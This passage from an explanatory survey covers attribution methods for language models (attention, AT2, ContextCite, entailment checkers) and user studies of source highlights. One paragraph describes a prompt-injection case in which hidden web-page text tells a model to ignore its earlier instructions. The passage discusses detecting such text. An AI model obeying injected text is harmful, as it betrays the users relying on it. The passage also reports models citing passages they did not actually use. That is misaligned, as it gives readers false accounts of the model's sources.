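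Papi and colleagues treat these correlations as percentages and conclude that cross-attention captures about 50% of input relevance, hence the "Half Explanation" in their title. But a correlation of 0.5 means that a straight-line fit to one set of scores accounts for 25% of the variance in the other, because that share is the square of the correlation. For the encoder's output, the share ranges from about 27% to 57%. These percentages measure how closely the attention and saliency maps match, and a saliency map is itself only an estimate of what the model used.

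A deletion test avoids this problem. Papi and colleagues removed the highest-ranked parts of the recording in steps of 5% and measured how quickly the smallest model's transcription errors increased. A higher score means the ranking was better at finding the parts that mattered to the transcription. Cross-attention scored 41.2, saliency maps reduced to one value per time step scored 52.9, and full saliency maps scored 91.3.

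The fairest comparison is between 41.2 and 52.9, since cross-attention also has only one value per time step. Much of the difference between 52.9 and 91.3 comes from information about frequency, which cross-attention can't provide. The saliency maps also have an advantage because Papi and colleagues made them by masking parts of the input. The comparison has no score for removing parts in a random order, which would show how much damage comes from removing any part of the recording.

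However, attention weights take far less time to compute than saliency maps. For the smallest model, transcribing about three hours of English speech and saving the weights took about two and a half minutes on one graphics card, while the saliency maps took about 27 hours. Papi and colleagues recommend using attention to supplement saliency methods, not replace them.

### AT2: learning which heads to trust

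Averaging treats all attention heads alike, although most of them may have little to do with the passage that matters. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, present AT2, which uses removal experiments to learn how much each head's weights say about influence. The score for a source unit s is

score(s) = Σ θₗₕ Aₗₕ(s), summed over all layers l and heads h,

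where Aₗₕ(s) is the attention that head h in layer l gives to the tokens of s, averaged over the tokens of the statement. The coefficient θₗₕ is the same for every text. If all the coefficients are equal, AT2 ranks sources exactly as average attention does.

In the earlier example with four heads, only the first head copied "$40" from the article, and averaging the heads made the final period look like the main source. If AT2 learned a coefficient of 1 for the first head and 0.05 for each of the others, "$40" in the article would score 0.90 and the period 0.16, without anyone having to pick out the copying head from heat maps.

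To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples and made 32 random removals for each, which required about 64,000 runs of the model. They adjusted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the total score of the remaining source units and the logit of the statement's probability. They removed source units by blocking attention to their tokens instead of deleting the text, so the other tokens kept their original positions.

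In tests on news summarization and three question-answering datasets, with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite run with many removals for each new example. Averaging the attention weights equally did much worse on Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 worked about as well when it learned from a general collection of instructions as from the task itself, so its coefficients seem to capture something stable about each model.

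One example shows why averaging attention over all heads fails. Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about an American football game and added that a kicker had scored from 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to those three numbers in the article, while two other heads attended to unrelated passages. The average over all heads was highest for a seemingly arbitrary token. AT2 and a method that removed parts of the input 256 times for this example both highlighted words related to the answer.

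Once AT2 has its coefficients, it needs no further removals. Scoring takes less than half as long as one run of the model, even if the software has to recalculate the attention weights. The 64,000 training runs take as much computation as using ContextCite with 32 removals on 2,000 responses, so AT2 uses less computation overall for a tool that handles more than 2,000 responses.

AT2 addresses much of the criticism from 2019 by using removal experiments to test which attention heads are informative in a particular model. Weights calibrated this way can predict the effect of removing input, but raw weights can't do so reliably. A developer who switches to another model would have to repeat the experiments. AT2 has been tested only on decoder-only models, so its success doesn't validate cross-attention maps from models such as PEGASUS, although the same procedure could calibrate them.

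AT2 adds up separate contributions, so it still can't represent two sentences that matter only together, or a fact that is lost only when every copy of it is removed. Attention also reflects all the words the model is considering, including those it doesn't write. Suppose that after "The council", a model gives "rejected" a probability of 0.5 and "approved" 0.4, and then writes "rejected". It may attend both to S3, about the mayor's opposition, and to S1, about the approval. Deleting S1 could make "rejected" more likely, so S1 would have a negative influence on that word, but AT2 could still give S1 a positive score because the model attends to it.

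*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why language models sometimes produce a word after being told not to use it. For prompts that strongly invited the word, average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model disobeyed and 0.012 when it obeyed. Average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases, so one could not tell from these averages whether the model had obeyed. *Semantic Gravity Wells* calls attention a "routing" signal, which indicates where information can flow from but not how the model uses it. Individual heads might still differ between the two cases, as AT2's results would suggest.

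### From influence to reasoning

An accurate influence score shows that a part of the input affected the output, but not how. If deleting S3 makes "The council rejected the bridge" much less likely, the model may have treated the mayor's position as the council's decision. Or the word "opposed" may have made "rejected" more likely, without the model representing anyone's position. S3 could get the same score in both cases, but the two errors might need different fixes.

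This limitation applies to any method that uses only inputs and outputs. ContextCite calculates its scores only from the probabilities f(v). If two models gave the same probabilities for every combination of sentences, they would get the same scores, however different their internal calculations were. More removals would make the scores more precise but would not distinguish the models.

A score can leave much of the interpretation to the researcher. Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted a string of characters into a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake, New York, to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarize it. The model refused, but ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence from the original article about a Vietnam War protester who had set himself on fire. Phi-3-mini also refused without the inserted string, so the score had identified a real cause. Cohen-Wang and colleagues inferred that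 the model was avoiding a sensitive topic, which is a plausible explanation that the score itself did not provide.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 on a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, and scored how much each sentence of that reasoning affected the answer. These scores can show that the answer depended on a particular written step. They don't explain how the model arrived at that step or how it turned the step into an answer, because the method treats the step as another piece of input.

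Researchers would have to intervene inside the model to distinguish the two explanations for "rejected". They could find where the model represents who opposed the bridge, change that representation from the mayor to someone else while leaving the word "opposed" in place, and measure whether "rejected" became less likely.

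## Text that supports a statement without having produced it

A sentence in an article can support a statement, influence it, do both or do neither. The bridge article contains an example of each, if we assume certain results from deleting sentences. Each sentence's ROUGE-1 score is computed against the whole summary and is the same whether the summary contains "backed" or "rejected".

| Source sentence | Words to explain | Supports them? | Effect of deleting it (assumed) | ROUGE-1 |
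|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 (start date and price) | "$40 million" | Yes | Large | 0.25 |
| S1 (approval) | "backed" | Yes | Small | 0.40 |
| S3 (mayor's opposition) | "rejected" | No | Large | 0.15 |
| S5 (opponents on cost) | "$40 million" | No | Small | 0.27 |

S4 is the ordinary case, in which the model takes the price from the article and the article confirms it. S1 supports "backed", but the model would have written that word without S1. The model misread S3. S5 disputes the price, and deleting S5 changes little.

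ROUGE scores S5 above S4, so no threshold would keep the sentence that supports the price and exclude the one that disputes it. In this example, it also scores the two sentences with little influence above the two with a lot. Deletion separates S4 and S3 from S1 and S5, but it can't distinguish a price the model copied correctly from an opposition it misread. Attention maps have the same problem, besides those described earlier, because a model can attend strongly to a sentence it misreads. Telling all four sentences apart requires a measure of influence and a separate test of support.

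Even then, a small effect from deleting S1 is ambiguous. The model may not have used S1 at all, or it may have taken "backed" from S1 even though other clues would have been enough without it.

A passage can also influence a statement without supporting it, even when the model hasn't misread the passage. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2025), the published version of the paper with the Berlin example, includes a document stating that Bonn is no longer Germany's capital. The document could help a model arrive at "Berlin", but a reader couldn't use it to confirm the answer.

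### Testing support directly

People can test whether an article supports a statement by putting "According to the article" in front of the statement and judging whether the result is true. Worledge and colleagues describe this test, which comes from earlier work on attribution. Annotators first check that the statement makes sense on its own, so "It will cost $40 million" fails until someone replaces "It" with "The bridge". "According to the article, the council backed a $40 million bridge" passes, but replacing "backed" with "rejected" makes it fail. The test concerns only what the article reports, so a statement can pass even if the article is wrong.

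An entailment model automates this judgment by estimating whether the source implies the statement. Some are small models trained on examples of supported and unsupported claims, and others are general language models with a suitable prompt. "Implies" is looser here than in formal logic, as Worledge and colleagues point out. Whether "approved" implies "backed" depends on ordinary usage, and two careful readers could disagree.

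A text can be highly similar to a statement without entailing it, partly because entailment has a direction. "The council approved the new bridge on Monday" implies "The council approved a bridge", but the shorter sentence doesn't imply the longer one. Cosine similarity, ROUGE F1 and BERTScore F1 give a pair of texts the same score in either order, so none of them can show which sentence implies the other.

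A single word can also turn a close match into a contradiction. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer et al., 2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms, cited to a calculus textbook. The citation is relevant because the textbook covers Taylor series, but the textbook defines them as infinite sums. Leung and colleagues built a test set of 624 claims with citations and deliberately introduced errors into many of them. About 79% of the cited pages were relevant to the claim, but only 18% supported it.

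When a sentence combines facts from several places, Worledge and colleagues suggest dividing it into clauses so that each can have its own source. S1 could then support the approval, but the checker would still need both S1 and S4 to establish that the $40 million is for the bridge.

### How often the checkers are right

A common test for these checkers is LLM-AggreFact, which contains 29,320 human-labeled claims from 11 datasets. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported claims. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, a general language model. A year later, the best results were only about two points higher. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports 79.5% for its system, which combines the judgments of three models, and about the same for the best single model on the public leaderboard. Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore, but they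 ran the full test only once and fixed the system's rules beforehand.

The average hides a tendency to accept too much. Hobbs and Hinson also scored two of their three models separately, and both missed about a third of unsupported claims. They did much worse on CNN news summaries:

| Checker | Supported claims accepted, all datasets | Unsupported claims rejected, all datasets | Supported claims accepted, CNN | Unsupported claims rejected, CNN |
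|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 89% | 67% | 97% | 37% |
| Model B | 88% | 66% | 98% | 33% |
| GauntletScore | 82% | 77% | 95% | 58% |

The CNN set has 501 supported summaries and 57 unsupported ones. Model A accepted 488 of the supported and 36 of the unsupported summaries, so about 7% of those it accepted were unsupported, compared with 10% of the whole set. A reader who saw "supported" next to a summary would therefore have learned very little. The figures for rejected summaries are imprecise because there are only 57 unsupported ones.

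Many of the missed summaries were accurate except for one detail, such as a wrong time or two sides swapped. GauntletScore correctly judged 15 CNN summaries that Model A got wrong, eight of them because it checked one sentence at a time. This is a good reason for a highlighting tool to run its checker on short statements.

Stricter checking can also reject claims that the source supports. GauntletScore rejected 35% of the supported claims in XSum's heavily reworded summaries. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five checkers on 11 datasets and found that they often disagreed with one another and were biased against text that was heavily paraphrased or drew on distant parts of the source. Entailment models therefore reduce the dependence on wording that makes ROUGE unreliable, but they don't remove it.

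Leung and colleagues tested eight language models on their deliberately misleading citations. F1 scores for identifying supporting citations ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences between models were within the margin of error. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) recommends treating any single checker's verdict as uncertain, which seems right given these figures.

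"Faithfulness" in that title means support. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) uses the word in the same sense, and reports that the share of cited claims supported by their sources rose from 0.45 to 0.58 for a small research assistant.

### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues ran an experiment, first reported in 2024, to test whether citations reflect influence. They gave questions from the NaturalQuestions dataset, each with five Wikipedia passages, to Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to cite its sources. The model first writes an answer without citations and then a version with them.

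In one case, when asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, Command-R+ answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers then added the words "Carl Weathers" to the end of an unrelated passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and ran the model again. It gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage along with the original two.

They counted a citation as unfaithful if the new answer repeated the original statement and cited the altered passage for it. They discarded cases in which the statement didn't reappear. The rate depended on where they planted the words:

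| Altered passage | Cases in which the statement reappeared | Altered passage cited |
|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant to the question but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for a different statement | 525 | 290 (55%) |

Wallat and colleagues summarize this as "up to 57%" of citations lacking faithfulness. The figure is the share of planted passages that the model cited under the most favorable condition, not the share of its ordinary citations that pointed to passages it hadn't used. In the *Rocky* example, the experiment doesn't establish whether the two original citations were faithful.

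Most of the altered passages didn't support the statement either, so the new citations are like S5 in the bridge example rather than S1. The evidence about passages that support a statement but weren't used to produce it is therefore indirect. If a model adds citations by looking for matching words, it has probably added some of its correct citations that way too, but the experiment can't be used to count them.

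The planted words may also have influenced the answer. Wallat and colleagues checked this by giving the model only the altered passage. For the 273 relevant passages that had gained a citation, the model reproduced the statement 57 times. Given only the passages it had originally cited, it did so 111 times. The lower number suggests that most altered passages weren't enough to produce the answer, but 57 is too many to ignore. If the model reads "Carl Weathers" at the end of a speech by Nixon, it could become more likely to give that name as its answer, and the citation would then point to text that affected the answer.

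### A control, and a lower rate

In the test described earlier, in which citations moved to an altered passage, Khan and Bhuyan repeated this experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a control. A model might have cited the altered passage even without the planted words, so they subtract that rate:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage, with planted words) − P(cites the passage, without them).

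In their main test, they planted words in a passage that the model had seen but hadn't cited for the claim. Removing those words restores the original input exactly, and because the model always chose the most probable next token, it produces its original answer. The control rate is 0 by construction, so subtracting it doesn't change the result.

The control matters more when the model has already cited the passage for another sentence. On one set of questions, all 69 answers cited the passage somewhere before it was altered, and 58 did afterwards. Without the control, this looks like a rate of 84%, although the planting slightly reduced the number of answers citing the passage. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the claim in question, the attributable rate on this set was 13%. Wallat and colleagues also matched citations to particular statements, so this problem doesn't explain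 their 55%.

Khan and Bhuyan put the rate on the three sets of Wikipedia questions at roughly one citation in seven, although the lowest of the three rates, 9.1%, is closer to one in eleven.

The rate was 14% on NaturalQuestions, which Wallat and colleagues also used, so the choice of questions probably explains little of the gap between 14% and 57%. A more likely reason is how many citations the models could give. Command-R+ cited three passages per statement on average and could add the altered one to its list. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage could be cited only in place of the original.

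The two studies also differed in which cases they counted. Wallat and colleagues started with 702 relevant but uncited passages and dropped the 226 cases in which the statement didn't reappear, while Khan and Bhuyan kept every case. If none of the dropped cases would have counted as unfaithful, including them would lower Wallat and colleagues' unfaithful share from 57% to 39%. The models, instructions and planted phrases also differed, so the remaining gap has no single explanation.

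Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, which in this case rewarded correct answers. The table shows how often each model's citation moved to the altered passage:

| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
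| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was significantly better than the original model, and R-Search was significantly worse on RAGTruth. This makes sense because the rewards didn't depend on whether a citation was right. The experiment could reliably detect changes of about seven percentage points, so it may have missed a smaller effect of training. It also gave the agents fixed passages, although they had been trained to run their own searches.

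Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another interpretation of the moved citations. Once a passage contains the words of the answer, citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages. They didn't check individual cases to see how often this interpretation fits.

Research on a model's internal calculations provides separate evidence that citing and answering can happen independently. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with a relevant or an irrelevant document. They copied internal vectors from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to begin a citation after its answer.

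The vectors for "Uganda" in the question had a strong effect on the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. These vectors seem to carry information about whether the same name appears in the document. The vector for the answer itself mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected. They conclude that the model can produce a citation by matching names, in a process that runs in parallel with answering. They studied only one small model and mostly very simple questions. They also measured what caused the citation, not whether the document had caused the answer.

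### What carries over to highlights

The models in both planting experiments wrote their own citations, so the 57% and 14% rates describe how those models cite and can't be used as error rates for ROUGE, BERTScore or attention highlights.

The distinction between support and influence does apply to similarity highlights. Wallat and colleagues call citations "unfaithful to the model by design" when a separate search adds them to a finished answer, and that description also fits these highlights.

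Similarity scores are also easy to manipulate by adding words to the source. If someone adds "backed a $40 million" to the end of S3, its ROUGE-1 score with the summary rises from 0.15 to 0.59, above the 0.40 for S1. A tool that marks the best match would then highlight S3, the sentence about the mayor's opposition, as the source of the summary, although the model wrote the summary before anyone changed the article.

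Ablation is also done after the text is finished, but it tests the model itself, so "by design" doesn't apply to it. The planting experiments don't show how well ablation or attention would perform. The removal experiments described earlier are better evidence of that.

### When support is enough

A reader who only wants to know whether a statement agrees with the article has little reason to care which sentences the model used. If S1 reports the approval and S4 gives the price, the reader can reasonably accept the summary whether the model read those sentences, guessed, or remembered another report. Similarly, a newspaper fact-checker who finds a document confirming a reporter's claim can approve it without asking whether the reporter had read that document.

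Wallat and colleagues argue that support is not sufficient, because users who know an answer came from the cited documents can judge it by the credibility of those documents. This would matter most in law and medicine, where the documents are complex and users may not be able to check the claim directly.

Proof that a model used a reliable medical paper doesn't show that the paper supports the model's claim, because the model can misread the paper, as it misread S3. A user who can't check the claim still needs someone else to confirm that the paper supports it.

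Wallat and colleagues also propose that when a statement came from a model's memory, the model should either cite no document or name "model memory" as the source. Without the citation, readers would lose a passage they could use to check the statement. A tool could instead show the passage as supporting evidence without indicating that the model used it.

A passage that supports a statement doesn't rule out others that contradict it. For example, a reader who sees only S4 won't learn that opponents dispute the price. Worledge and colleagues point out that judging a claim about a drug's effectiveness may require all the relevant studies. In such cases the reader needs a wider search for evidence about the statement, whether or not that evidence helped produce it.

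### When influence matters

People who have to predict or change what a model will do need to know which text influences its output. Suppose a hospital's model summarizes patient records and writes "no known allergies" for a patient whose record contains those words. Highlighting that line as support would be correct. But if the model writes the same phrase for almost everyone, it will also write it for a patient with a penicillin allergy. Changing or deleting the allergy line in the first record and rerunning the model would reveal the problem before that patient arrives, while checking whether the record supports the summary would not.

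Developers also need to know which source text influenced a statement when they correct errors. As Worledge and colleagues observe, finding that a statement is false does little to explain why the model wrote it. A test of influence can identify a sentence the model misread, such as S3, or sentences it merged, as in the Bennett story.

Text planted to manipulate a model can control the answer without supporting or even resembling it, so a search for similar or supporting passages could easily miss it. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in a web page telling any model that reads it to ignore its earlier instructions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on handwritten instructions and on strings that an algorithm had optimized to hijack the model. For the resulting answers, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.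 Some text ranks first even when there is no attack, so someone still has to read the top-ranked text to decide whether it is malicious.

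## How source highlights affect readers' checking

A source highlight can expose an error only if someone reads the marked passage and compares it with the statement. Researchers have tested how well people do this by giving them machine-written summaries and answers, some of them wrong, and varying the evidence shown alongside. Most of the experiments described here used links written by a language model or passages chosen by people, and none used ROUGE, BERTScore or attention weights to choose the evidence.

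Studies that include wrong answers show whether readers accept errors. Testing whether the highlights themselves mislead readers also requires wrong or irrelevant highlights, which few studies include.

### Less searching

A highlight can save time by shortening the search for evidence. A reader checking "$40 million" can go straight to S4 instead of reading the whole article. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with BM25, the closest signal to ROUGE in these experiments because it matches words.

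Researchers asked 162 people to judge 15 answers about three news articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers contained plausible mistakes that the researchers had asked a model to write. Each person saw the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, or a language model's explanation of the answer.

| | Full article | BM25 paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
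| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The two estimates are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The groups' overall accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount, but the kinds of mistakes they made differed greatly. People who read the explanations accepted almost all the answers, including more than half of the wrong ones. They were about as confident in their judgments as the other groups.

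The BM25 paragraphs cut checking time by about 28% and, if anything, made readers too suspicious. They replaced the article instead of marking passages within it, and they weren't deliberately misleading. Irons and colleagues also excluded people who had barely opened the evidence, so the results apply only to readers who look at it.

Links can also help people find errors they would otherwise miss. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) used GPT-4 to link phrases in summaries of medical notes to passages in the notes. Twenty people answered questions about the notes, with links for half of the questions. When the summary contained a real GPT-4 error, they answered 70% of the questions correctly with links and 12.5% without. They also took 1.8 minutes per question with links and 2.9 without. Their confidence didn't change significantly.

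The researchers chose questions that required people to notice a conflict between the summary and the note. Without such a question, a reader might never look at the relevant phrase. The researchers didn't add wrong links on purpose, but experts who checked 159 links made the same way found 12 incorrect and another 18 slightly off in meaning.

To test their links from generated text to data fields, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had 60 people check summaries of basketball games. The researchers created errors by replacing a reference with one to another field that had a similar value. The links still showed where each number came from, so a reader could discover that a player's "rebounds" were really assists. The results suggest that links made checking faster and more pleasant.

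### When highlights save little

In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) found almost no benefit from highlights in science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. They compared ways of finding the sentence that best supported each of 125 summary clauses. SuperPAL, the trained classifier described earlier, put the right sentence among its top three 61% of the time, compared with 38% for BM25, 31% for ROUGE-1 and 30% for BERTScore. They therefore used SuperPAL for the reader experiment.

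Annotators then checked 50 correct clauses and 50 into which the researchers had inserted a wrong name or a negation. They worked with no highlights, SuperPAL's highlights, or highlights that the researchers had picked by hand:

| | No highlights | SuperPAL | Picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% | 92% | 92% |
| Median time per clause | 41.4 s | 48.2 s | 40.4 s |
| Median time, first five clauses | 115.6 s | 84.6 s | 60.4 s |

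The highlights saved time at first, but the advantage disappeared as annotators got to know the story. This fits the idea that highlights help by shortening the search, which matters less once people know where to look. Accuracy also had little room to rise above 93%, whereas Kambhamettu and colleagues' readers started at 12.5%.

Even the hand-picked highlights didn't improve accuracy, so a better matching method wouldn't have solved the problem. For a newspaper reader who checks one sentence and leaves, the times for the first five clauses are probably a better guide.

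### Highlights that make errors look right

In *HoT* (2025), highlights made people worse at catching errors. A language model highlighted the important facts in a question and the places where its answer used them. Sixty-three students judged answers to arithmetic and reading problems, and half of the answers were wrong. Both groups of students saw the same answers, but only one group saw the highlights.

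Students with highlights took 47 seconds per answer instead of 62. They recognized 84% of the correct answers, compared with 79% without highlights, but caught only 55% of the wrong ones, compared with 72%. Individual results varied widely, with standard deviations of 20 to 30 percentage points.

*HoT* argues that highlights should still improve overall accuracy in ordinary use, because models are usually right. At these rates, highlights would improve it whenever more than about 75% of the answers were correct. But overall accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally. If 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, readers with highlights would reject about 140 correct answers instead of 191, but accept about 45 wrong ones instead of 28. For a doctor checking a summary for a missed allergy, the extra missed errors would matter more than the drop in wrong rejections.

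Differences between the tasks may explain why these highlights hurt while the links in medical notes helped. A medical link leads to a passage that can contradict the summary. In an arithmetic problem, the model can copy every marked fact correctly and still add the numbers wrongly. The matching colors then make the answer look right, although they don't show whether the addition is correct. The AI explanations that Irons and colleagues tested similarly give readers arguments for a conclusion instead of leaving them to compare the texts.

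Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effects of explanations and sources separately in an experiment with 308 people. The participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant whose answers were sometimes wrong. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. The sources came from existing AI products, and the researchers didn't test the effect of replacing any with irrelevant links.

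### Deliberately bad highlights

In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) varied the quality of highlights to measure the harm from bad ones. More than 1,300 online workers sorted research abstracts and product reviews, for example by deciding whether a review was about a book. Other workers had supplied most of the highlights, and two researchers had rated their usefulness. Depending on the group, 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the documents had useful highlights, and another group saw no highlights.

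Ramírez and colleagues found that good highlights didn't significantly improve accuracy over no highlights. Workers sorted reviews faster when every highlight was useful, taking a median of 9.5 seconds instead of 15.6. On the same reviews, the group with 33% useful highlights was less accurate than every other group, including the one whose highlights were all useless. They suggest that workers who saw only useless highlights learned to ignore them. Occasional good highlights may therefore lead people to keep relying on a poor tool.

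The damage was clearest on abstracts whose highlights could lead a worker to the wrong decision. When workers judged whether a paper involved technology for online socializing, their F1 on these abstracts ranged from 0.18 to 0.55 across the groups, compared with 0.72 over all abstracts for workers without highlights. The abstracts differed between comparisons, so some of this gap may reflect their difficulty.

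This is good evidence that bad highlights can mislead people, but sorting documents differs from checking a summary. A worker sorting documents may take a misleading highlighted phrase as the answer, while someone checking a summary has a specific claim to compare with the highlighted text.

*Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (2024) found that adding errors to the explanations accompanying search answers changed users' ratings of the answers on most qualities, but not on correctness or factuality. Users also didn't give lower factuality ratings to answers that contained planted errors, perhaps because they didn't know the subject well enough.

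### Missing what the highlight leaves out

A highlight can also narrow readers' attention to the marked text, so someone who reads only S4 may accept the price and miss the dispute over it in S5. Most accuracy tests would count this as a success because the summary agrees with S4. None of these experiments placed a qualification outside the highlighted text and measured how often readers missed it.

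The available evidence is indirect. Krishna and colleagues asked five annotators about using highlights on model-written summaries, and three said the highlights alone weren't enough to judge a clause. Some highlighted sentences left out a character's name or used a pronoun that was unclear out of context. Four of the five also regularly searched the document for keywords, especially when a clause seemed wrong, since confirming that something is absent requires reading beyond the highlighted text.

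*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) found that text extracted as evidence often misled people into accepting wrong answers. On a screen, longer extracts worked better than single sentences. This supports showing the sentences around a highlight, although they wouldn't include a qualification several paragraphs away.

The BM25 experiment suggests that missing context can also make readers too cautious. For answers that combined several facts, people shown three paragraphs accepted fewer answers than people shown the full article. Their accuracy was also lower, but not significantly. Irons and colleagues speculate that readers rejected answers when the paragraphs didn't contain enough evidence. Such caution would protect readers against invented statements, but it wouldn't help with S5, because S4 seems conclusive and gives them no reason to look further.

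### Trust without checking

Many people never open the evidence. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and received answers with zero, one or five citations. The researchers found the citations by searching Google for pages related to the finished answer. Some participants instead received citations from other people's questions.

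Participants trusted answers with citations more, even though they checked the citations for fewer than 10% of the answers that had any. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, but more than answers with none. Participants who checked citations gave lower trust ratings, which could mean that checking made them doubtful or that doubtful people checked more.

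Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment with 4,927 people in the United States, using answers from Google on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Adding broken or invented reference links increased trust about as much as adding valid ones. The random citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment may have been easier to spot, because hovering over one showed a web address that often had nothing to do with the question.

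Differences in the tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that sources reduce reliance on wrong answers. Kim and colleagues asked people to find correct answers, while Li and Aral asked how much people trusted an answer and whether they would share it, which gave participants less reason to investigate. Higher trust is also appropriate when the answer is right, and neither trust experiment measured how many errors people caught.

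More recent figures suggest that checking is still uncommon. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) recorded how people used references in several chat systems. Rates were highest for ChatGPT, whose users pointed at about 22% of references and clicked about 12%. Users were highly satisfied even with systems that gave less accurate references.

### Labels, colors and missing matches

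Readers may take the label "source" to mean that the model used the passage, while "similar passage" means only that the passage resembles the generated text. None of these experiments showed people the same highlight under different labels, so the effect of the wording is unknown.

Irons and colleagues described their two aids differently. They accurately called the BM25 passages "a few relevant paragraphs from the article". They told the other group that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but their prompt asked the model to justify the answer, although the model sometimes disagreed. The promise of an independent check may have contributed to the high acceptance rate, but the evidence also differed, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the description.

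*Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) tested two ways to show an answer's sources: numbered references and color highlights of varying strength. Both increased trust, but neither made accuracy easier to judge. Li and Aral instead used color to show the model's certainty. Marking uncertain text in orange reduced trust, and trust remained lower than with no colors even when confident text was marked in green as well. Readers could easily mistake a strong similarity match for a sign of certainty, so a tool that shows both needs to explain the difference.

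Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) suggested short quotations from sources to make checking easier. The researchers recommend showing sources on demand in a dropdown menu instead of a pop-up. Both are sensible ways to reduce effort, but a short quotation leaves out context, and participants' preference doesn't show that people would catch more errors.

Designers also have to decide what a tool should show when it finds no match. One of the question-answering models that Ramírez and colleagues used to generate highlights marked text even when the document contained no evidence. They recommend leaving such documents unmarked or saying that there is no answer. In Kambhamettu and colleagues' tool, a missing link could warn readers that a phrase had no basis in the note, but it is unclear from the results how often readers understood it that way.

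In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that used language models and embeddings to split answers and scientific papers into claims. It marked claims in an answer that no paper supported, and claims in the papers that the answer had left out. Twenty-six NASA researchers edited AI-written drafts about Mars exploration with this tool and with a version that had ordinary source highlights.

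Researchers using PaperTrail trusted the language model less than those using ordinary highlights, rating it 3.68 out of 7 compared with 4.22. But they kept about as much of the drafts. The similarity between the original and edited text was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary highlights. They also found PaperTrail harder to use. Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that lower trust isn't enough to change behavior when people lack the time or energy to act on their doubts. However, the drafts contained no planted errors and the similarity score counts every edit equally, so the score can't show whether people left mistakes in the text or kept sentences that were already correct.
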